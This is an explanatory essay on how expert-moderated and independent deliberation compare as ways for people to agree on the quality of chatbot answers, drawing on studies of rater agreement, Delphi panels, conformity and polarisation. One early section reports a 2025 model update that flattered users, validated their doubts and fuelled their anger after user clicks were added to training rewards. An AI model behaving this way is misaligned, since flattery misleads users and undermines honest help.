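# Expert-moderated and independent public deliberation as ways to agree on the quality of AI outputs

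## What are the two methods, and why use either to judge AI outputs?

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a judgement before settling on it, usually in discussion with others. Juries deliberate, as do the citizens' forums that governments consult on schools, policing and city planning. More recently, researchers have tried deliberation on AI outputs, because people often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is good, fair or appropriate. In *expert-moderated deliberation*, members of the public discuss the answer in a group run by someone with expertise in the subject, in leading discussions, or in both. In *independent deliberation*, people deliberate without an expert present, either in a group or alone. No known experiment has randomly assigned members of the public to one method or the other to judge AI outputs. Most of the evidence on how the methods compare therefore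 comes from political discussion, health policy and data labelling, and how well each finding applies to chatbot answers has to be judged separately.

### A disputed answer

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) is a Google DeepMind study of how people from four underrepresented groups in the United States want chatbots to behave. One group saw an exchange in which a user asks what a computer science PhD at Berkeley costs, then mentions coming from a rural part of Southeast Asia and asks about scholarships. The chatbot replies that the user would likely be eligible. When the user mentions having a bachelor's degree in computer science and five years' work as a software engineer, the chatbot reverses itself and says that, after five years in industry, the user is "no longer considered underprivileged".

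People could object to this answer for several reasons, or not object at all. The chatbot cites no source for the rule it describes, which some scholarship may or may not have. Its tone is brisk to the point of being dismissive. It infers privilege from a job title without knowing the user's income or family circumstances. It is also fair to ask whether working one's way into a profession should count against an applicant at all. Two raters (people who score or label an item such as a chatbot's answer) might give the same low score for unrelated reasons, while a third finds the answer plausible and scores it high.

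The participants, who were Southeast Asian themselves, raised some of these points. One would have preferred the chatbot to admit that it was not in a position to judge and to refer the user to someone who was. Another worried about discouraging a person from higher education when cost might already be an obstacle. The exchange is not typical, because the researchers had one chatbot provoke another and then picked conversations that they expected to fall between harmless and objectionable. It therefore illustrates what a dispute looks like without indicating how common disputes are.

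### What depends on the ratings

Developers use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer's system scores them against a set of reward signals, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in April 2025. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used to train an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the signal that had limited this behaviour.

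Ratings were also misleading when OpenAI tested the update. The small number of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement, launched the update, and began withdrawing it within days.

Ratings can also inform written rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. The company turned their disagreements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, into proposed amendments. Staff adopted some, deferred others and set some aside.

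Raters often disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset in which five people rated each of roughly 30,000 candidate replies in everyday conversations, such as planning a trip or cancelling a subscription. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The mean Cohen's kappa was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

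These raters compared each reply with one by a professional writer, for content and for style, and marked whether it was a reasonable way to continue, but they did not score overall quality. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did ask about quality and deliberately left the word undefined. Their 33 raters, drawn from a graduate computer science course, reached kappas of 0.43 to 0.48 on 720 conversations. This looks like better agreement, but their version of the statistic gives partial credit for near misses, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. I read both as showing substantial, but far from total, disagreement on ordinary material.

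### What the expert does, and what "independent" means

An expert can do three separate jobs in a deliberation. A *moderator* runs the discussion by explaining the task, sharing out speaking time, asking for reasons and keeping people on the subject. A program can also do this job. A *content expert* answers questions about, say, scholarship rules, without running the discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses such an "expert on tap" as distinct from the mediator. The third job is *adjudication*, in which designated people, often experts, review conflicting ratings and settle on one.

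Bergman and colleagues mostly gave these jobs to different people. Specialists in hateful speech suggested themes before the groups met, a professional moderator ran the sessions, and other specialists later checked whether the written rules matched what participants had said. Nobody ruled on the scholarship answer, and participants did not have to agree on it. But the moderator also knew language models well and explained them to the group, and so supplied knowledge as well as running the sessions. One person often does two jobs like this, which makes it hard to tell which job influenced the group.

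"Independent" can also be confusing. In this comparison it means independent of an expert, so it includes a group talking without a leader. In data labelling it normally means *alone*, which would exclude such a group. For example, the human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) first picked a statement independently. After reading a debate, they either discussed it freely, discussed it under a requirement to reach consensus, or voted independently with no discussion.

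The solitary form, *individual reflection*, stretches the usual meaning of deliberation. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, define the term as small-group discussion and exclude internal reflection. It is still worth including because people who spend twenty minutes on a question may change their minds without talking to anyone, and without a solitary condition, researchers will attribute that change to the discussion.

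| Arrangement | Who runs the discussion | Who supplies knowledge | Who settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-moderated deliberation | An expert moderator | The moderator, a content expert or the members | The members |
| Program-moderated group | A program | The program or the members | The members |
| Group with a content expert only | The members | The content expert | The members |
| Independent deliberation as a group | The members | The members | The members |
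| Individual reflection | Nobody | The person | Each person; someone may then count or average |
| Adjudication | Varies; often there is no discussion | The adjudicator | The adjudicator |

A group that reads a briefing beforehand still counts as independent if no expert attends, though it is better informed than a group without a briefing. Members can settle the verdict by reaching a consensus, taking a vote or giving their own final scores.

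### Why raters disagree

Whether discussion helps should depend on what causes the disagreement. Some disagreement comes from error, as when a rater skims, gets tired, or misses a false statement that someone else catches. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classes lapses of attention as random disagreement, as distinct from the systematic disagreement that comes from unclear instructions or a rater's stable biases. The random part is not small. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that raters answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Discussion is most likely to help with errors like these. If the scholarship rule does not exist, one member who knows this can show the rest. Discussion does not help if nobody knows, or if the member who knows keeps quiet.

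Raters can also disagree because a task is ambiguous, in which case both can be right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the example of a cautious answer that people may prefer where safety is critical and dislike in casual conversation. If the instructions don't specify the setting, raters will imagine different ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with human coders mainly on texts where the humans also disagree with each other, so the cause is more likely to be unclear texts or instructions than faulty models.

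Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute more of the disagreement to the question raters are given. Their raters scored answers one at a time and, separately, chose between the same answers in pairs. The two formats produced sharp disagreement on largely different items, with an overlap of 0.25 where 1 would mean identical sets. Only two people rated each item, so chance must explain some of the mismatch. If the finding holds, though, a group could resolve many disputes just by agreeing on what the question is. It would need to write down its interpretation so that the next group starts from the same one.

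The hardest disagreements are over values. A *contested judgement* is one on which informed people differ because of their values, standards or interpretations, and not only because of error. Expertise does not remove these disagreements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to mental health prompts on eight factors. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing their differences on practice items. Their reliability on the separate factors was still between 0.087 and 0.295, and anything under 0.40 is conventionally considered poor.

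The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 because they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought a suggestion to seek professional help was enough. Each applied a coherent standard, so averaging their scores gives a number that doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's judgment.

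The study can't show whether more discussion would have fixed this, because it included only three people and had no comparison group that skipped the session. I suspect the psychiatrists could have agreed on a scoring rule on whether an answer must mention that it comes from an AI, and then applied it consistently. That would have raised the statistics, but the real dispute would have moved to the choice of rule. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which concerns judgements of streets and public spaces, suggests that discussion can also help identify contested criteria. Its participants sometimes reinterpreted the criteria or revised their ratings after talking in small groups, and the protocol records any remaining disagreement so that organisers can mark a criterion as contested. Streets differ from chatbots, but people who rate chatbots could do the same.

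*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how common each cause is. It examined two datasets in which several people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It then coded the likely causes in samples of these cases, allowing more than one per case. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts played a part in 20% and 22%, and the length of the answer in 38% and 44%. In MultiPref, 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request.

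The coding was subjective, and the researchers agreed on it only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Still, plain mistakes do not seem to be the main cause of disagreement. Much of the remaining disagreement is about taste. A group arguing about the right length for an answer has little to discover, though it can choose a house style.

### The case for each method

People who favour an expert moderator argue that letting everyone speak does not give everyone an equal say. Myers and Mendelberg describe the ideal in democratic theory as free, equal and open-minded exchange, but note that education, wealth and prejudice affect who speaks and who is taken seriously, even when everyone may attend. A good moderator can reduce this inequality by sharing out turns and asking people for reasons. An expert can also stop a group from agreeing on something false about scholarships or how chatbots work.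 Bergman and colleagues, despite their deference to participants, accept that public preferences can conflict with human rights and that expert judgement may then be needed to correct them. Supporters of expert moderation can also cite the GPT-4o episode, in which testers' unease was a better guide than users' approval, although the testers were judging the model, not moderating a discussion. After surveying 1,000 people, OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes to its rules would need more deliberation and more expert input.

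Defenders of independent deliberation reply that whoever runs a discussion can influence its conclusion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that efforts to improve a deliberation can slide into "cooking the books" if they silence minority views, and a human moderator can do this as easily as a program. Experts also bring their own values. If any one of the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had led a public group, its members might have mistaken that psychiatrist's clinical philosophy for plain competence. People who live with the consequences of an answer know things about it that specialists may not, such as how it feels to hear from a machine that one is no longer underprivileged. When people deliberate alone, nobody can dominate or defer to anyone, and the method is far easier to scale. OpenAI gathered rankings and reasons from its thousand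 people without holding any discussions.

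## How can we tell whether a group has reached stable agreement?

Members of a group can agree about a chatbot's answer at the end of a discussion and disagree again a week later. Agreement is *stable* if it persists when people later judge alone, and if other groups reach it by following the same procedure. Checking for this requires several rounds of ratings, more than one group, and a statistic for comparing the rounds.

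### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to explain, but it misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each accept 95 of 100 answers at random will still agree on about 90 of them.

Chance-corrected measures discount the agreement expected by luck. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters who label the same items:

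κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. If rater A accepts 75% of answers and rater B accepts 70%, then by chance they would both accept 52.5% (0.75 × 0.70) and both reject 7.5% (0.25 × 0.30), so the expected agreement is 60%.

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 outputs is acceptable, discuss the outputs, rate them again immediately, and then rate them a third time, alone, a week later.

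| | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| Just after | 70 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 90% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Alone, a week later | 62 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 78% | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Before the discussion, kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.375. The discussion raises it by about 0.36, but a week later only 0.07 of that gain remains, a loss of about four fifths. A researcher who stopped after the second round would miss this loss and report that the deliberation had succeeded.

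The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short formula for alpha when there are two raters and two labels. Before the discussion, the raters differed on 25 outputs, and their 200 ratings were 145 acceptances and 55 rejections, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 25) / (145 × 55), or 0.376.

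Alpha and kappa are nearly equal here, but they calculate chance agreement differently. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) explains that alpha pools both raters' labels before working out what chance would produce, while kappa uses each rater's labels separately. If all 25 disagreements had run the same way, with A accepting and B rejecting, alpha would still be 0.376, but kappa would rise to 0.42. Kappa can therefore be higher when one rater is consistently more lenient, which is one of the reasons Hayes and Krippendorff reject it as a measure of reliability. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two measures as mathematically equivalent for two raters with unordered labels and no missing data, but this example meets those conditions and the values differ.

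Kappa suits two raters and unordered labels. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and Fleiss' kappa handles more raters if every item gets the same number of ratings. Alpha covers any number of raters, ordered or numerical scales, and missing ratings. At least one experiment on group discussion has applied it to how members would divide money between charities.

The choice of version can change alpha a great deal. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Alpha was 0.48 when the four points were treated as unrelated labels and 0.76 when they were treated as an ordered scale, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Hayes and Krippendorff call 0.76 modest. It would be "substantial" under the popular labels of Landis and Koch, though James notes that those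 thresholds are not universally accepted.

Chance correction can also give surprisingly low scores to raters who usually agree. If two raters both accept 90 of 100 outputs and disagree on the other ten, with each rejecting five, they agree 90% of the time but have a kappa of −0.05. This kappa is correct, since they show no shared ability to spot a bad answer, but a reader needs the raw counts to understand it.

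### Four tests of a consensus

A researcher can put four tests to a group's consensus:

- **Convergence:** are members' judgements closer together than before?
- **Persistence in private:** do they stay close when members judge alone later?
- **Reproduction:** do other groups reach the same verdict by the same procedure?
- **Support by reasons:** do members hold the verdict for compatible reasons?

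Many studies test only convergence. In a Delphi study, for example, a panel, usually of experts, answers a questionnaire in at least two rounds and sees feedback on the group's answers in between. Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 of these studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*. In 81% of them, consensus meant that a set percentage of the panel, typically 70%, 75% or 80%, gave a certain rating. This differs from the percent agreement between two raters. If 75% of a large panel endorses a statement and the rest do not, two members picked at random will give the same answer only about 62% of the time.

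These thresholds are conventions, and a panel's chance of meeting one depends partly on the questionnaire. In a comparison that Schifano and Niederberger cite, a 75% cut-off produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point scale, partly because the definition of consensus included more points on some scales than on others.

Some panels grade their consensus instead of declaring it reached or not. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British Delphi study, required 85% agreement, sent statements with 70% to 85% back for another round, and reported whatever remained unresolved as an area of divergence. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, combine ratings with reasons:

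| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% agreement, with clearly shared reasons |
| Conditional | Differing ratings that shared conditions can reconcile |
| Operational | 67–74% leaning the same way, with only minor reservations among the rest |
| Divergent | No coherent agreement on the score or the reasons |

The conditional category would suit disputes that depend on the setting, such as those over cautious answers. But the moderator in this study decided which disagreements could be reconciled, so the categories reflect the moderator's judgement as well as the panel's.

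Reaching an agreement threshold is weak evidence that the agreement is stable. Only 9% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed stopped because judgements had become stable. Many studies drop items once the panel agrees on them, which makes it impossible to check whether the agreement lasts. Panels also lose members, shrinking by 19% on average in studies where they did not grow. If dissenters are more likely to quit, consensus will rise without anyone changing their mind.

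*Peri-operative pain management in major lower extremity amputation in vascular Surgery*, another Delphi study, reports agreement and stability separately. Of its 44 statements, 32 reached strong consensus, and nearly all of those changed by less than 10% between the last two rounds. This is better evidence of stable agreement than a consensus threshold alone, but it doesn't show that the agreement would persist in private, because Delphi panellists answer again after seeing feedback from the group.

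### When agreement is not independent

Feedback is also a problem, because once raters have seen the group's verdict or a reference answer, a high kappa may only show that they can copy it. Hayes and Krippendorff require raters to work independently, since a reliability statistic is meant to show that different people, given the same instructions, would produce the same data.

In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) collected chat discussions about chess puzzles and trained people to label what each message did in the conversation, whether it expressed a hedged opinion, and whether a similar message from an AI moderator would help. Twelve trainees labelled 34 messages, saw the reference labels, and revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%, and kappa from 0.494 to 0.884. Zhu and colleagues warn that the later figures measure how trainees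 responded to the reference, not how reliably they label messages independently.

They also had 12 complete discussions labelled again by people who could not see the existing labels. Kappa was 0.715 for the message's function, 0.923 for hedging and 0.610 for usefulness, compared with 0.916, 0.894 and 0.842 for the trainees' revised labels. The two sets of scores come from different messages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people did learn to recognise hedging, which has fairly concrete markers such as "maybe". Agreement fell most for usefulness, the most subjective of the three. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is good seems closer to judging usefulness than to recognising hedging.

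The chess puzzle discussions also show that a group can move closer to agreement while its choices get worse. Players chose a move alone, discussed it in small groups, and then chose again, and a chess engine scored the moves. Choices improved on average, but in the cases where the most popular move gained a larger share of the group, choices improved in 143 and worsened in 102. In 60 cases, at least one player had started with the best move, but the group's most popular final choice was a different one. Zhu and colleagues could detect these failures because chess has right answers. A group judging a chatbot's tone has no engine to check against, so the same mistake would look like a successful consensus.

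### Judging alone again

We can test whether agreement persists by asking people to rate the same items again later, in private. Psychologists use this method to distinguish private acceptance from public compliance, which disappears once the group has gone. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, children rated faces again a day after seeing their peers' ratings. Higher peer ratings still influenced the children's own ratings, but lower ones did not.

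Nobody has settled how long to wait before checking whether agreement has lasted. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found, from interviews with people who produce labelled data, that very few check whether a rater is consistent over time and that the field has no agreed interval for doing so. Evidence on conformity suggests that a few days is too short. In *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods*, learning what other people liked still influenced participants' food ratings three days later. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* cites a finding that conformity in judgements of attractiveness lasted up to three days but not beyond seven, so a follow-up on day three would have made that effect look persistent. The effects of deliberation can also fade. In one experiment, discussion moderated people's views, but the moderation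 later wore off.

A judgement can persist after a long delay and still be wrong. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* reports an experiment in which 90 minutes of social learning with deliberately biased feedback shifted how people judged simple images. The shift was still there up to six weeks later, when they were tested alone. Politeness cannot explain a shift that lasts in this way, but people can sincerely hold on to an error that a partner taught them.

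A follow-up also needs a comparison group, because ratings can change without any influence from the group. In *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, participants rated faces for trustworthiness, saw a group rating, and rated the faces again half an hour later. Their ratings moved towards the group rating on 46% of trials and away from it on 26%. Some of the movement towards the group must also have been due to chance, especially for ratings near the end of the scale, which have little room to move except inwards.

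How much ratings drift depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed fairly well about similarity of form (an alpha of 0.606) but poorly about similarity of meaning (0.329). Yet when the same rater scored a pair again after a substantial delay, the score never changed by more than one point. Much of the disagreement about meaning therefore probably came from lasting differences between raters, which discussion would have to address.

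### Other groups, and their reasons

A group's verdict can last for years and still depend on who happened to take part. Hayes and Krippendorff consider reproducibility the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes repeating a labelling task at different times and with different pools of raters, then comparing the results. Its stability measure for numerical ratings is the correlation between the combined scores from two repetitions. However, correlation does not detect a constant gap between scores. If one group scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though the groups score every answer differently. It is safer to report agreement as well.

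A proper repetition of a deliberation needs new members and, if the group has a moderator, a different moderator. Otherwise a moderator who steers every group towards the same answer will make the procedure look reproducible.

Members' reasons for their ratings matter because raters will have to judge answers that the group never discussed. If two members mark down the scholarship answer, one for its tone and the other for its missing source, they will disagree about an answer that is polite but unsourced.

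The Deliberative Reason Index is an attempt to measure this. It compares members in pairs to test whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree, to a similar degree, about what to do. The chapter *Deliberative reason index* treats the result as a property of the group, not of any one member. A group can score well while disagreeing if its disagreements about what to do match its disagreements about the considerations. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums on politics and found that it rose in the vast majority. Applying it to chatbot answers would require someone to choose a new list of considerations, such as accuracy, tone and caution.

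### Conformity and reconsideration can look alike

Suppose four people score an answer 1, 3, 7 and 9 out of 10, and after discussion they score it 3, 4, 6 and 7, in the same order. Each person has moved halfway towards the average of 5, and their ranking is unchanged. Now suppose their final scores are 6, 3, 7 and 4 instead. The average and spread are the same as before, but the harshest critic has moved from 1 to 6 and the strongest supporter from 9 to 4. The first pattern could be mere conformity, while the second suggests that some people reconsidered. The group's average and variance alone would not distinguish the two.

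Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose measuring this reordering, which they call opinion mixing, alongside two more familiar kinds of change:

- **Rank change** uses Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of people, subtracts the share whose order reversed from the share whose order stayed the same, and so runs from 1 (no reordering) to −1 (complete reversal). In the example, tau is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.
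- **Variance change** is the percentage by which the spread of opinions grew or shrank.
- **Softening** is the negative of the correlation between people's initial opinions and how far they moved. It is positive when high scorers tend to come down and low scorers tend to go up.

They applied the measures to two large online events run with Meta. The 2022 event, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 event, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups with an automated moderator, and put questions to expert panels. Randomly assigned control groups did none of this but answered the same surveys, which used a scale from 0 to 10.

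| Median across questions | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Variance change | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Participants who deliberated had a lower tau on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. Variance was less predictable. In 2022 it rose on 28 questions among those who deliberated and on only two among the controls, so discussion sometimes increased disagreement. Extreme views softened slightly more with deliberation, but most of the softening also appeared in the control group. Much of the softening is noise. Goyal and colleagues calculate that people answering at random both times would score about 0.71.

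The extra mixing may be a sign of genuine reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues interpret it, but conformity could also produce some of it. They calculated tau across all participants rather than within each discussion group. If someone who starts at 4 joins a group that averages 8, and someone who starts at 6 joins a group that averages 2, both can move towards their group's average and end up in reverse order. Calculating tau within groups would help to separate the two explanations. More careless answers after a long event would also lower tau.

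A third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups and no control group, offers some evidence about whether giving reasons affects opinions. Opinions moved towards the side that received more support in the discussion, even among people who said nothing on the topic. This link was stronger where speakers justified their views with examples or anecdotes, but not detectably stronger where they made novel arguments. The data are observational, so the justifications may not have caused the movement.

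The 2023 event is the closest of the three to judging AI outputs, but its participants answered policy questions and did not rate particular AI outputs. Because the event tested briefings, discussion and experts together, it cannot show what expert moderation adds to independent deliberation.

### Counting groups instead of people

People who have talked to each other no longer provide separate pieces of evidence. The *design effect* estimates how much this matters when a researcher averages ratings across groups of equal size:

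design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between groups. With 20 groups of six and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 120 participants provide about as much information as 60 independent raters. If every group reaches complete consensus, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 6, so the 120 participants provide only as much information as 20 independent raters.

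The more agreement a discussion produces, the fewer independent observations it leaves. Before random groups meet, ρ should be close to zero, and counting individuals does little harm. After they meet, counting individuals can make a chance difference between two methods look well established. Zhu and colleagues avoid this in their main analysis by testing the average gain across 107 sessions rather than across their 1,057 pairs of individual choices. Goyal and colleagues treat survey questions as their units, even though the same people answered many of them after talking in the same rooms, so their very small p-values probably overstate the certainty. The similar result in two separate events is more persuasive.

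Adding more outputs does not solve the problem either, because the two invented raters had only one conversation, even though they judged 100 answers. The number of moderators also matters. If one expert moderates ten of a study's 20 groups and the other ten meet without an expert, researchers cannot separate the effect of expert moderation from the effect of that particular person.

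## What happens when people deliberate without an expert?

Groups often agree without an expert, and sometimes without a moderator. Whether their agreement can be trusted depends on how they reached it, which can't be inferred from the final score. Nearly all the experiments on this question concern politics, morality or money, so they are better evidence of how people influence each other than of how well people would judge a chatbot.

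### How members come to agree

Suppose four people have each privately scored the scholarship answer out of 10 and now have to agree on one score. The first to speak gives it a 3 because the chatbot cited no source for its rule. The others learn of a flaw they may have missed, and they also learn the position of someone they have to agree with. Either piece of information can change their scores.

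Discussion can change members' scores in three ways. Suppose the first speaker gives an answer a 3 because it lacks a source. *Shared arguments* give a member who scored it 8 without noticing the missing source a reason to lower the score, the same reason they would have had after noticing it alone. *Conformity* may lead that member to offer a 5 if the second speaker also says 3, either to avoid an argument or because they assume that two people who agree are probably right. *Deference* leads members to give extra weight to someone who sounds sure, speaks well or has high status outside the group.

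Shared arguments give the best reason to trust a group's result, because an outsider can check them. They can still mislead, since the group hears only the arguments its members bring. If every member dislikes brisk chatbots, they will produce plenty of complaints about tone and perhaps no argument for a blunt answer. Deferring to a confident member helps when that person knows the subject. Someone who has administered scholarships should count for more than the rest, but the group may give the same weight to someone who only sounds experienced. Conformity gives almost no reason to trust the result, because a person who changes their view to match the others adds no evidence. The next speaker may still count that person's agreement as evidence.

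Glaeser and Sunstein, in *Extremism and Social Learning*, accept that a group can grow more extreme because its members rationally learn from what the others know, but they find this explanation implausible in many settings. They describe people as "Credulous Bayesians", who adjust too little for the particular circumstances behind what they hear. If three raters have all read the same angry article about chatbots, their opinions together amount to roughly one piece of evidence, but a fourth rater may well treat them as three.

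Like the chess discussions, logic puzzles show how often a group agrees on a mistake. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) analysed 100 online groups that had discussed which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The paper describes no moderator. Everyone finished with the correct cards in 11% of the groups and with the same wrong cards in 13%. Discussion still helped overall, since average accuracy rose in 41% of groups and fell in only 4%.

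Even the consensus rate depends on how researchers treat participants who never posted a message, who made up about a fifth of the total. When their last recorded choices are included, 24% of the groups reached full consensus. The figure rises to 57% when only people who posted are counted. Anyone who reports how often raters agreed after a discussion also has to decide whether to count the silent ones.

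### Like-minded groups

In group polarisation, discussion moves a like-minded group past the average of its members' opening views, towards a more extreme version of what they already thought. For example, five people might score a cautious chatbot answer 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 on a scale with a midpoint of 5, then all give it an 8 or a 9 after talking. The group has polarised because its scores have moved further from the midpoint, even though its members now agree more closely.

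A group that already leans towards caution can become more cautious in three ways. Its members mostly bring arguments for caution, so each hears new reasons on only one side. Members who want the group's approval may also move a little further in the direction it seems to favour. And someone who hears others confirm a tentative view will often hold it more confidently, which makes them more persuasive.

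Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied deliberation among 63 citizens of Colorado. They formed five groups of liberals in Boulder and five groups of conservatives in Colorado Springs. Participants privately recorded their opinions on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then discussed the issues and tried to reach a consensus on each one, and afterwards its members filled in the same form again in private. No expert moderated the discussions, and a designated monitor only opened numbered envelopes of instructions as the group finished each task.

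The Boulder participants became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs participants became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Opinions within the groups became more uniform. The anonymous forms showed these changes too, which suggests that members weren't just being polite in front of each other. However, members completed the forms in the same session, so the forms don't show whether the new opinions lasted the week. The experiment also had no politically mixed groups for comparison.

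A researcher who recruited only in Boulder would have seen five groups move in the same direction and might have concluded that the procedure gives reproducible verdicts. This is the most worrying part of the result for chatbot ratings, because developers who recruit raters from one profession or one university course could make the same mistake.

Mock juries, which deliberate without an outside moderator, show a related problem. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied how more than 500 of them decided punitive damages. When jurors rated how severely to punish a defendant, deliberation raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. When they set an amount in dollars, deliberation made the awards more erratic, and arguments for a higher award tended to prevail over arguments for a lower one. Discussion can therefore bring the members of each group closer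 together while making it harder to predict what the next group will decide. When people discuss chatbot ratings, arguments for caution may have a similar advantage, because it is easier to describe the harm a risky answer might do than what the user loses from a needlessly cautious one.

### Moral disputes in groups of three

Polarisation is less common when a group starts out divided. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with live audiences of 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Participants heard short moral scenarios and privately rated how acceptable the action in each was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. In groups of three, they then had two minutes per scenario to agree on a rating, or write an X if they couldn't. Speakers on stage read out the scenarios and kept time, but nobody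 moderated the groups. In Buenos Aires, participants then privately rated each scenario again.

The scenarios included an abortion at 20 weeks and parents who smother a crying baby to save the rest of their family from soldiers. Between 34% and 56% of participants chose 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Groups still agreed most of the time. In Buenos Aires, 9,498 of the 13,047 final confidence ratings came from people whose group had reached a shared rating, which implies agreement in about 73% of debates. The researchers told participants that agreeing brought no advantage, though groups presumably still preferred writing down a number to writing an X.

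Several features of the members' initial ratings predicted whether a group would agree:

- **Distance:** groups agreed less often when their lowest and highest ratings were further apart.
- **Confidence at the extremes:** groups agreed more often when the members with extreme views were unsure of them. This effect was clearest for the member who found the action least acceptable.
- **Confidence in the middle:** groups agreed more often when the member with the intermediate rating was highly confident. Navajas and colleagues call these people "confident grays".
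- **Symmetry:** groups agreed more often when the middle member stood about halfway between the other two than when two members started close together against a third.

Groups split two against one found it harder to agree, although simply following the majority should have made agreement easier. The middle member had the most influence on the shared rating. After discussion, 45.5% of the members at the extremes changed their private ratings, compared with 12.8% in a control group of students who rated the scenarios twice without discussing them. In groups that agreed, the starting view of the person at the opposite extreme accounted for roughly a third of the weight in an extreme member's final rating, compared with close to zero in groups that did not agree.

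This looks more like an exchange of views than plain conformity, but deference could produce much the same pattern. Navajas and colleagues did not control what people said to each other. A confident member in the middle might have had good arguments for both sides, or might just have sounded sure. The symmetry result is weaker than the others because the control data showed that ratings would converge slightly more in symmetric groups even without a conversation.

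Across all the Buenos Aires debates, the group's average became more extreme in 41.1% and less extreme in 42.5%. The middle member's influence helps to explain both results. A group that starts at 0, 5 and 10 has a moderate in the middle, so it tends to settle on a moderate rating. A group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3 but a middle member at 9, and the group polarises if that person wins the argument.

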